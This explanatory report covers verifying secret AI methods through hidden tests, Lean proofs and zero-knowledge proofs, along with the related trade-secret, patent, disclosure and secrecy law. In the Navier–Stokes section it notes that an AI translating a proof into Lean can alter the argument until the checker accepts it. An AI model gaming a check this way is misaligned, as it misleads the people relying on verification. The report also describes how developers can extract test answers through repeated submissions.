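Anagrams are weak commitments because the same letters can spell different things. In 1610 Galileo used a 37-letter anagram to record that he had seen Saturn as three bodies, which was how the planet and its rings looked through his telescope. Johannes Kepler rearranged all 37 letters into a Latin line greeting twin children of Mars, and concluded that Mars had two moons. A less honest author could have waited to see which reading turned out to be true and then claimed that one. Hooke's 14-letter anagram also has only about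 1.2 billion arrangements, which a modern computer can list quickly.

Hooke sealed a theory, whereas the laboratory in the example sealed a forecast. Ilya Sutskever could do what Hooke did by publishing the hash of a page that states his learning principle. Revealing the page later would prove that he had the idea by the time he published the hash. Until then, the hash would give nobody a reason to think the page was worth reading.

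### Test questions that someone else holds

An independent examiner can check a developer's reported scores by writing secret questions and marking the answers itself. If the developer runs the system, the examiner sees only the answers, but the developer sees the questions. If the examiner runs it, the questions stay secret, but the developer has to hand over a working copy of its program. ARC Prize does both, testing commercial models over the internet with one set of puzzles and competition entries offline with another.

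In either case, outsiders learn how well the system did on questions its makers had not prepared for, but nothing about how it works. Microsoft's score on OpenAI's test set was a weaker form of proof because OpenAI, which held the test set, was another developer with an interest in the result.

A developer can work out a test's answers if the examiner allows too many attempts. If a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the examiner reports only the total score, a developer can find every answer in about 100 submissions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls. Repeated attempts inflate the result even without this trick. If a developer submits 20 versions of a model that would each score 60% on average over 400 questions, the best of them will usually score about 64% or 65% by luck. The examiner therefore has to limit the number of attempts and publish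 that number.

The examiner also has to be independent. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the questions and solutions. Epoch AI kept a smaller set that OpenAI had not seen. Some developers now let outside evaluators inspect their systems in confidence, which a later section covers because it matters more for public risk.

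### Answers that a computer can check

Some answers are easy for anyone to check. A company that claimed to have a fast way to factor large numbers could publish the factors of a number that nobody else had managed to factor, without explaining its method. Anyone could then check them by multiplying. Finding that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes a while by hand, but checking it takes seconds.

Mathematical proofs can also be checked without revealing the method that found them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. About 45% of them came with code in the programming language Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language. The code states a theorem and every step of its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms of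 logic and from earlier steps. The kernel could have bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

Outsiders can confirm a theorem without knowing anything about the system that proved it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* included ten summaries of the model's reasoning and estimated that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. But the company did not name the model or publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the model's design remained unknown.

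The checks were useful almost at once. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how a sign error led to the withdrawal of three manuscripts that had no Lean code: the one containing the error and two others that depended on it.

Readers still have to check that the code states the right theorem. Suppose a paper proves that n² + n is even for every whole number n, but its code proves this only for numbers below 1,000. Lean would accept the code because its proof of the narrower theorem is valid, and a hurried reader might think Lean had confirmed the paper. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quoted Xena's finding that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since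 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the claim. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result.

The written proof and its Lean code can also differ. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in its paper. An AI that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it, so a successful check does not show that the original text is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a real solution, and OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs.

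Formal proofs also reveal more than they seem to. In October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists. The committee later released the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, argued that the code established a weaker kind of existence than the official prize problem asks for. Because the code was public, he could base his argument on the theorem itself instead of a press release. Woit also reported that within hours other groups were using AI agents to reconstruct the unpublished explanation from the code. The proof revealed the mathematics but nothing about the model.

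A list of correct theorems leaves out the failures. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results that it judged significant. These cover 372 problems, about 9% of the total, but the model's success rate is unknown because OpenAI may have held back correct but minor results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that the company should also publish the problems that the model had not solved, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

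Lean cannot show who found a proof, either. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which accompanied an earlier release, OpenAI said that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, while the model had generated the arguments. Outsiders have to take its word for this. Two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. Checking the proof cannot settle the dispute, because it would be valid either way.

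### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. The friend holds one in each hand, puts both behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether they swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you would be right only half the time, so your chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. Your friend is then convinced that the colours differ but still does not know which ball is red.

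A developer cannot play this game with every reader, so modern systems replace the friend's random choices with numbers computed from a hash of the prover's own material. This keeps the prover from choosing easy questions. With the right software, the prover can show that a public program ran correctly on a private input. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the computer security firm Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two hidden numbers. A reader can verify that it produced 5 but cannot tell whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

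In March 2026 Google's quantum computing team used this technique for a real scientific claim. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and much web traffic, and a large enough quantum computer, which does not yet exist, could break it. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that an attack would need at most 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that mostly determine how long the attack takes. A second version would need more qubits but fewer gates. The team wanted defenders to know how far these requirements had fallen, but thought that publishing the circuit, the exact sequence of operations, might help attackers.

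The expensive part of the attack is an operation called point addition. Google's public program takes the secret circuit for it as input and does four things:

1. It computes the circuit's SHA-256 hash and publishes it, which fixes the circuit that the proof is about.
2. It derives 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own contents, so that changing the circuit also changes the test.
3. It simulates the circuit on all the inputs and stops if any answer is wrong.
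4. It counts the circuit's resources and checks that they stay within 2.7 million costly gates and 1,175 logical qubits.

Anyone can check a short proof that the program finished. A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of at most 0.99^9,024, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. Readers can calculate the total gate count themselves. The full attack uses 28 point additions, each needing 2,700,000 gates plus 196,608 for table lookups, which comes to about 81 million gates, below the 90 million that the team claimed. The proof reveals two general features of the approach, but both were already common in published work.

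Trail of Bits exploited flaws in Google's program to forge a proof that passed the original checks, for a circuit that appeared to beat both of Google's. The program did not verify that every instruction in the secret circuit was valid. An invalid instruction could make the simulator carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it, so the forged circuit used almost 6 million of these gates but was counted as using none. Another flaw let the circuit erase a qubit, which is not allowed in this kind of quantum circuit. Google fixed the program, and the flaws did not affect its scientific claims. As with Lean, the cryptography can be sound even if the program checks something slightly different from what readers think it checks.

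The proof did not leak the circuit, but the secret did not last long. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, reported in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (1 June 2026) that André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in France, had taken about two months to build circuits that needed similar resources and slightly fewer Toffoli gates. Gidney wrote that Schrottenloher had pieced the key ideas together from the Google team's earlier papers, including one on a more efficient way to multiply.

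Gidney gave three reasons why such secrets are hard to keep. Announcing a hidden solution attracts more people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and criminals learn from the announcement whom to threaten. OpenAI helped its competitors in the second way when it announced o1. Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly." That may be too strong as a general rule, because his team had already published most of the ingredients. A developer that had published fewer clues might keep its secret for longer.

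The obvious use in AI would be to prove a model's loss. A developer could publish a hash of the weights, wait for new text to be written, and prove that the hidden model reached a certain loss on that text. Readers would no longer have to worry about leakage or false reporting. However, the public program would have to be general enough to run many designs, because a program written for one model would reveal its architecture, which may be the core method.

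The main obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. Google's proof covered several billion steps of an ordinary processor, while a language model with 100 billion weights may need around 200 billion arithmetic operations to predict a single token. Specialised methods are much faster. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. If each run covered 2,000 tokens, a test set of a million tokens would take up to 125 hours on one machine. A model 100 times as large might take 100 times as long, although a developer could divide the work among many machines. Proving has probably become faster since 2024.

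Proving how a developer trained a model takes far more computation. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving the 10,400 steps in the first stage of DeepSeek's R1 training would take 108 days, and it would probably take much longer because DeepSeek's model has about 67,000 times as many weights.

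### What these proofs leave unexplained

Vicarious could have used these techniques in 2013 if they had required less computation. An independent examiner could have chosen the CAPTCHAs, and a zero-knowledge proof could have shown that the hidden program solved 90% of them. This would have answered LeCun's complaint about companies that choose their own test data. But it would not have supported George's claim that the company had needed to understand how the brain reads CAPTCHAs, because a program that worked nothing like a brain could have passed the same test. Ian Goodfellow's group built such a program the following year, and it was more accurate than Vicarious's.

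Even a complete proof may not explain much to people. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof, so mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, although nobody can read the whole argument. People or AI systems can still search the code for the reasons it is true, whereas a test score contains no such reasons.

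Sealed forecasts come closest to testing a theory, but a wrong theory can forecast well. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre, yet it predicted the planets' positions well enough that astronomers used it for more than a thousand years. Similarly, a formula that predicts a model's loss could be accurate whether the model was learning general rules or memorising more patterns. A correct forecast favours one theory over another only if the two predict different results.

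OpenAI could test Pachocki's compression theory this way. Using the comparison from the previous section, between two base models with different losses and the same further training, it could seal a forecast of the gap between their scores. The theory predicts a clear advantage for the model with the lower loss, while someone who thinks later training matters most would expect a small one. An outside examiner could then score both models without seeing their weights. Outsiders would still have to trust OpenAI that the further training was the same, since proving it would be too expensive at present. The theory would also have to be public for outsiders to judge the result, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the forecast followed from it.

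## What trade-secret and patent law allow

A developer that publishes a theory, or a proof that its hidden system works, still has a secret implementation that competitors would like to take. The owner of a trade secret can sue people who obtain it dishonestly, but rivals are free to work it out for themselves. Some laws also require AI companies to disclose information they would rather hide, and others let a government forbid a developer from publishing.

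### What counts as a trade secret

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows trade-secret owners to sue in federal court. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), a trade secret can be "scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information" in almost any form, including formulas, methods and computer code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

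Most other countries use a similar test. Article 39 of TRIPS, the intellectual-property treaty that binds members of the World Trade Organization, requires that the information be secret, that it have commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Legal framework*). A 2016 EU directive sets the same three conditions, according to a summary by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Under these rules, information can be secret even if every part of it is public, as long as the exact combination is not.

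A training algorithm is the easiest case for trade-secret protection. John Villasenor, a professor of law and engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, told a committee of Congress that trade secrets can include an AI system's algorithm, its source code, the process of choosing training data and what a company learned while testing. Villasenor (2025), in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, adds that companies with "open" models have trade secrets too, since they usually release the weights but keep more valuable things secret.

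Hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training starts, qualify as trade secrets mainly as a combination. Ten settings with five plausible values each allow 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, recipes, and the best one may be hard to find even if every value in it appears in published papers. A single setting, such as the one that DeepSeek changed to improve PPO, has a weaker claim to protection. A competitor who thought of changing it could have found the better value in a few runs, so a court might well decide that the information was too easy to obtain.

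The legal definition of a trade secret covers scientific information, which can include a theory, but the information must have economic value because it is secret. Legg and Hutter would have gained little commercially by keeping their definition of intelligence secret, because knowing it does not help anyone build a product. Sutskever's learning principle could qualify if it improves training and his company limits who hears it. A theory stops being a trade secret once its owner publishes it.

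Publishing a theory can also end trade-secret protection for an algorithm that the owner never released, if competent engineers can readily work out the algorithm from the theory. This is close to the second condition for the separability claim. Publishing AIXI did not make any practical agent easy to work out, but a company that announced the 2015 one-line change to neural networks would have had no secret left in that line of code.

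A company can even own a trade secret that it does not understand. Villasenor gives the example of an AI system that has adapted until no employee knows how its algorithm works. An employee has the system write a description of the algorithm, leaves the company with it unread, and uses it to build a competing product. Villasenor thinks the company should be able to sue, because the legal definitions of a trade secret depend on what other people know and do not require the owner to know anything. A developer with an algorithm to hide but no theory to publish, the case a sceptic might raise against the Hacker News commenter, would therefore have legal protection.

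Winning a lawsuit is harder because the owner has to describe what the defendant took. Villasenor gives "an AI-based algorithm for stock trading" as an example of a description that is too broad. The owner has to give more detail as the case goes on, though a judge can order everyone involved to keep it confidential.

### Whether an idea is concrete enough

California courts have disagreed about how far trade-secret law protects ideas. In *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010), a state appeal court wrote that the law "does not protect ideas as such", a passage quoted in Morgan Lewis' *California Appellate Court Holds That General Ideas Are Protectable Trade Secrets*. The court reasoned that the secret is the information that communicates an idea to someone else. On that view, a company could protect a confidential paper explaining its theory, but not the theory itself.

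Four years later, another panel of the California Court of Appeal was more willing to protect ideas as trade secrets, in *Altavion, Inc. v. Konica Minolta Systems Laboratory* (2014). Altavion, a small company, had invented a barcode for checking whether a printed document had been altered. It explained the technology to Konica Minolta's laboratory under a confidentiality agreement, and the laboratory then put the concepts into patent applications in its own name, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Appellate Decision Strengthens Trade Secret Protections for Ideas and Compilations*. When Altavion sued, the laboratory relied on *Silvaco* to argue that general ideas belong to patent law and so cannot be trade secrets. The court disagreed and upheld the judgment for Altavion.

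The judges sorted Altavion's information into three tiers. The most general was the idea of a barcode that lets a document authenticate itself. Altavion could not protect this idea because it had described the barcode to other companies without a confidentiality agreement. The most specific tier was the algorithms and source code, which would have been trade secrets, but Altavion had never shown them to the laboratory. Altavion won on the middle tier, its design concepts.

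In AI, the top tier resembles a general theory of intelligence, the middle tier a principle such as Sutskever's, and the bottom tier an implementation. Altavion's general idea did not qualify as a trade secret because Altavion had disclosed it, so the ruling does not prevent an owner from protecting an equally general idea that it has kept secret. But the ideas in the case were all for one product, and a court might be less willing to protect an account of how learning works in every brain and machine. Courts in other states do not have to follow the ruling.

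*Pythagoras and the Geometry of Intellectual Property* (2014), a commentary by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, criticized the court for wrongly assuming that patents protect ideas, when patent law specifically excludes abstract ones. The objection is right about patents, but it makes the laboratory's argument worse. If ideas could not be trade secrets because they belong to patent law, and patent law excluded them too, the owner of a valuable abstract idea would have no protection even against theft.

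### What rivals may still do

Trade-secret law prohibits certain ways of obtaining or using information. The U.S. Code defines "improper means" to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, spying and breaking a duty of confidence, but not independent derivation or reverse engineering. The reason, according to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), is that an exclusive right to a secret would hold back innovation and competition. Two companies can therefore own the same secret, and neither can stop the other from using it.

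André Schrottenloher matched Google's hidden quantum circuits by working from published papers. Trade-secret law treats that as a proper means, so Google could not have claimed that he took its secret. A laboratory likewise could not make that claim against a rival that worked out its training method after reading a published theory.

The law on reverse engineering is less clear for AI models that people use over the internet. The EU directive allows people to study a product they acquired lawfully, unless a contract forbids it, and AI companies' terms of use commonly prohibit customers from using a model's answers to train competing models. A customer who did so would probably be breaking a contract, but not necessarily taking a trade secret. Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax is more serious because it involves fraudulent accounts, and misrepresentation is an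 improper means of acquiring a trade secret. Anthropic would still have to show that the answers revealed something secret.

Under the directive, a trade secret does not include the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work. Villasenor explains that an engineer who has spent five years developing algorithms cannot take them to a new job, but may use the design skills gained from that work to write new ones.

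Trade-secret law is harder to apply to a short principle than to code. An engineer who left Sutskever's company could leave every file behind but would still remember a principle that fits in a sentence. The company would call it a trade secret, and the engineer might argue that it is part of what any good researcher learns. The more general the principle is, the stronger the engineer's case, so a theory is probably harder to protect from departing staff than an algorithm.

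### Taking out a patent and then publishing

Inventors who want both credit and protection often hear advice to patent an invention before publishing it. A patent lasts 20 years from the application and binds nearly everyone, including people who later make the same invention independently. In return, the inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. A trade secret can last indefinitely, but its owner loses it if others find it out.

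US patent law covers processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter. It does not cover a theory, because the Supreme Court has long held that laws of nature and abstract ideas cannot be patented, calling them "the basic tools of scientific and technological work".

*Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012) concerned a way of adjusting a drug's dose by measuring a related chemical in the patient's blood. The Court held that the relation between the chemical's level and the drug's effect was a law of nature, and that telling doctors to measure the level and take it into account did not make it patentable. *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) concerned the use of a computer as a go-between to reduce the risk that one side of a trade would fail to pay. The Court held that this was an abstract idea and that running it on an ordinary computer did not make it patentable. Judges now first ask whether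 a patent claims a law of nature or an abstract idea. If it does, they look for an inventive concept that makes the claim more than a patent on the law or idea itself.

Legg and Hutter's formula would be ineligible for a patent because it is a mathematical definition. Pachocki's theory that intelligence comes from compression would probably be ineligible too, and adding "on a computer" to the claim would not change that. Hutter could not have patented AIXI by stating its equation, but Veness and colleagues might have been able to patent their method of approximating it.

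A training algorithm has a better chance of getting a patent if it improves how the computer or the model works. In 2025 an appeals panel at the US Patent Office withdrew an objection to a Google DeepMind application for a way to train a model on new tasks without losing its skill at earlier ones. The panel treated the method as an improvement to the model. That year a federal appeals court rejected patents that applied ordinary machine learning to event schedules and television broadcast maps, because they did not improve the machine learning. A developer could also patent a set of hyperparameters, but a rival might avoid the patent by choosing slightly different values.

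Google filed its first patent application on the transformer in May 2017, a few weeks before "Attention Is All You Need" appeared, and received a US patent in 2019. Publishing first usually rules out a patent in Europe, although US law gives inventors a year after publication to file. Other companies built products on the transformer despite the patent, and Google is not publicly known to have sued any of them over it.

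Patents on training methods also have practical weaknesses. Rivals can read the description and use the method inside their own data centres, where the patent owner cannot see it. A US patent does not generally stop a company from training a model in China. The transformer patent took more than two years to be granted, while open-weight developers now trail the leaders by months. A developer that expects its lead to be short therefore has good reason to keep the algorithm secret. It can only keep the theory secret or give it away.

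### Redaction in AI disclosure laws

Some recent laws require AI developers to publish information. California's main such law, *SB 53* (2025), applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments. These rules do not require a company to publish its training algorithm or its theory of why the model works.

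A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the full text for five years, so the original should still exist if the state later investigates. The redaction clause does not require a regulator's prior approval, but the same law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

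By Anthropic's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the computing threshold in California's definition of a frontier model. If that account includes all the computing that California counts, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, California does not require transparency reports for these models. Better algorithms can reduce the computing a model needs, so secret improvements in training may help keep a model outside the disclosure rules. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, a California state agency must recommend whether to update the definition.

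New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The redaction clause in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the original act, is worded almost the same as California's. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* confirms that the final law kept the clause. Large developers must also send both states regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

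The EU's AI Act lets officials see more. Companies that have put new general-purpose models on the EU market since August 2025 must publish a summary of their training content. Under the act's preamble, the summary should be broad rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. The companies must also document their training methods and main design choices and give the documents to the EU's AI Office on request, which must keep trade secrets confidential. The EU's trade-secrets directive leaves such rules in place, so a company cannot refuse to hand over information just because it is a trade secret.

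Villasenor objects that a government collection of AI secrets would attract foreign hackers, who have broken into US government databases before. He accepts that regulators sometimes need confidential information, but wants them to promise confidentiality and ask for little. His worry applies more to documents the EU's AI Office has requested than to text redacted under California's rule, which stays with the company.

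### xAI's challenge in California

A separate California law, Assembly Bill 2013, has no redaction clause, and it has led to the main court case on AI disclosure and trade secrets. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover at least 12 topics, including the datasets' sources, roughly how many data points they contain and whether they include copyrighted material. LawAI points out that the law does not specify how detailed the summary must be.

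Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state in December 2025. In a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it argued that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how xAI trains its models. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be such property. xAI also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, and that it is too vague.

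In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes his reasoning. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had written mostly about the industry in general and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. xAI came closest on free speech, where he saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win. But he thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it helps customers compare products, so California has to meet a less demanding standard than it would for other speech. xAI also argued that the law was vague, but he noted that it had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint.

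xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. The judges appeared sceptical of its case at the hearing on 18 November 2026, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

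Anthropic and OpenAI have already published summaries, which suggests that a company can disclose something about its data without giving up its core method, though these summaries may not be detailed enough to comply. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) supports the law and stresses that developers do not have to publish weights, source code or every detail of the architecture. Even a ruling for xAI would concern facts about data and would not settle whether a state could make a company publish a theory.

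### Secrecy imposed by the state

Scientists have sometimes kept secrets for the public's sake before any law required it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of possible US restrictions on AI, describes how physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940. One unpublished result was that graphite would work well in a reactor. The secrecy worked partly because German scientists who tested graphite themselves got the wrong result and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

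Congress made nuclear secrecy compulsory in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act restricts information about designing nuclear weapons and producing their materials from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it, so lawyers call such information "born secret". Trade-secret law protects a person who makes a discovery independently, but the act can restrict even a private citizen who works out a bomb design alone.

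In 1979, the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article for about six months, until other people published similar information and the government dropped the case. No appeals court decided whether the restriction was constitutional.

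Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a government agency thinks that disclosure would harm national security. The inventor can't get a patent while the order lasts, but can ask for compensation. Orders last up to a year and can be renewed, and more than 5,000 have been in force in recent years. In 1978 the office issued one to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and withdrew it after protests. A developer who follows the advice to patent and then publish could therefore be barred from doing either. This is much less likely to happen with a theory, because there is no reason to submit one to the Patent Office.

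Mark and Scher examine a similar scheme for AI, based on the Atomic Energy Act, in which agencies could classify research done outside government. Publishing that research would then carry penalties like those for other classified information. They think Congress would have to pass a new law to allow this.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers an international agreement that would ban some research and monitor other work, but he does not decide which research belongs in each group. He lists 28 ways to check that countries comply, including review before publication. He also cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading open-weight models with less computing power than eight H100 processors provide, which is too little for inspectors to detect reliably. So even if a government stopped a laboratory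 from publishing such a method, others could still find it.

In the United States, the main legal obstacle to stopping a publication in advance is the First Amendment. Courts presume that such a prior restraint is unconstitutional, and the government has to show that the publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply this test to classified AI research, especially academic research, though courts might give a company's research less protection. The government would struggle to meet the test for a theory, since a paper on what intelligence is could cause harm only after somebody had turned it into a working system. A complete training algorithm would come closer to meeting it.

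The best-known case on software is *Bernstein v. Department of State*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. A federal court held that source code is speech. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 1999 but did not extend the ruling to object code, the instructions a computer runs directly. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the panel's decision does not bind other courts.

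Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If they are right, US officials trying to slow the spread of an AI advance could much more easily stop a company from releasing its weights than from publishing its theory.

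## Commercial incentives and the norms of open science

The law mostly leaves developers free to decide what to publish. Their decision depends on what earns money and on what researchers expect of one another, and these often conflict.

### The commercial argument

The usual case for keeping core methods secret has five steps:

1. Research on advanced AI is very expensive.
2. A company will pay for research only if it expects to keep enough of the gain.
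3. Once a company publishes a core method, its rivals copy it and the gain disappears.
4. Companies that had to publish their core methods would therefore do much less research.
5. Secret research is better than none, so companies may keep their core methods secret.

Suppose a method costs $100 million to develop and earns an extra $20 million for every month that nobody else has it. If rivals need eight months to find it themselves, it earns $160 million and the company makes a profit. If publication cuts the lead to three months, the method earns only $60 million, and a company that expected this would not develop it.

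The same calculation shows that the argument gives little support for hiding a theory. If the company published only a general theory and its lead fell from eight months to seven, it would earn $140 million and the research would still be profitable. The argument justifies secrecy only for information that would help rivals a lot, and if the separability claim is true, some useful theories would not help them that much.

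Companies also pay for research that they give away. Google published the transformer, and DeepSeek published how it trained R1. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that companies do research partly to understand and use other people's discoveries, a benefit they keep even if they publish. A defender of secrecy can answer that Google published the transformer before anyone knew how much money it would make, and that a company that knew would have acted differently. This is probably true, and it makes the case for secrecy stronger now than it was in 2017. The last step in that case is a moral judgement that assumes the research is good for the public, which people who think advanced AI is dangerous may not accept.

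In a 1962 paper the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why companies have trouble earning money from ideas. An idea can be expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy. Once it exists, society does best if everybody can use it for free, but then nobody earns anything by producing it. Arrow concluded that companies left to themselves would spend too little on research. He expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, because its results are mostly useful for making further discoveries, and the company that paid for it rarely makes all of them. He thought governments and nonprofits should pay for much of it.

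A general theory of intelligence is basic research in Arrow's sense. By his reasoning, a company will pay for such a theory only if it is a by-product of building something, or if the company expects to turn it into a method before anyone else does.

### Selling an idea that buyers cannot see

Arrow also noticed a problem with selling ideas, now called Arrow's paradox. Buyers can't tell what an idea is worth until they hear it, but once they've heard it, they no longer need to pay for it.

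The paradox is worst for a start-up whose main asset is a theory. Suppose ten start-ups each tell investors they know a principle worth $1 billion, and only one is right. Investors who cannot tell them apart should pay at most $100 million for any of the ten. The start-up that has the principle may refuse that price, while the other nine will accept it, so investors who realise this will offer even less.

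Confidentiality agreements are of limited help because investors who hear many similar proposals usually refuse to sign such agreements. If they signed, they could be sued for funding a competitor with a similar idea. A patent lets its owner describe an invention publicly and still charge for its use, but theories cannot be patented.

In 1994 the economists James Anton and Dennis Yao showed that an inventor with no legal protection can still make money by telling one company the idea, then asking for payment not to tell its competitor. If the company would earn $100 million as the only one with the idea but $30 million if a competitor had it too, it should be willing to pay up to $70 million for the inventor's silence. The inventor profits at the public's expense, since the buyer is paying to keep the idea from spreading. A large AI company that bought a start-up for its theory could be paying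 partly to keep the theory from competitors.

Investors can also bet on a person. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $1 billion within four months of its launch in June 2024. By October 2026 it had raised $8 billion in total, including $5 billion from the chip maker Nvidia, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Investors may have heard more in private than Sutskever would say on a podcast, but his record must have mattered a lot. Much of that record is published research, including a 2012 paper on image recognition with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton that helped start the boom in deep learning. An unknown researcher with the same secret principle could probably have raised only a small fraction of the money.

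A start-up whose theory is safe to publish could avoid the paradox by letting investors and critics examine the theory and charging for the method. But a theory vague enough to be safe, like the four properties that Vicarious drew from neuroscience, may not persuade anyone to invest.

### The scientific argument

The classic account of open science is a 1942 essay by the American sociologist Robert Merton. He argued that scientists share a set of norms, including one he called "communism", which later writers usually soften to "communalism". Under this norm, findings belong to the whole community because every scientist builds on earlier work. Discoverers earn recognition, and a law may carry their name, as Hooke's does, but they have no right to control who uses their findings.

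One of Merton's examples was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English physicist who left much of his work unpublished. In the early 1770s he measured how the force between electric charges weakens with distance. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785, and it now bears Coulomb's name. Because Cavendish did not publish, other physicists went more than ten years without a result they could have used.

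Merton described how scientists think they ought to behave, which does not prove that they behave that way or that anyone else must. In interviews that Ian Mitroff reported in 1974, scientists who studied the first moon rocks also accepted a norm of secrecy. Keeping results secret protected them from theft and gave the scientists time to check their work.

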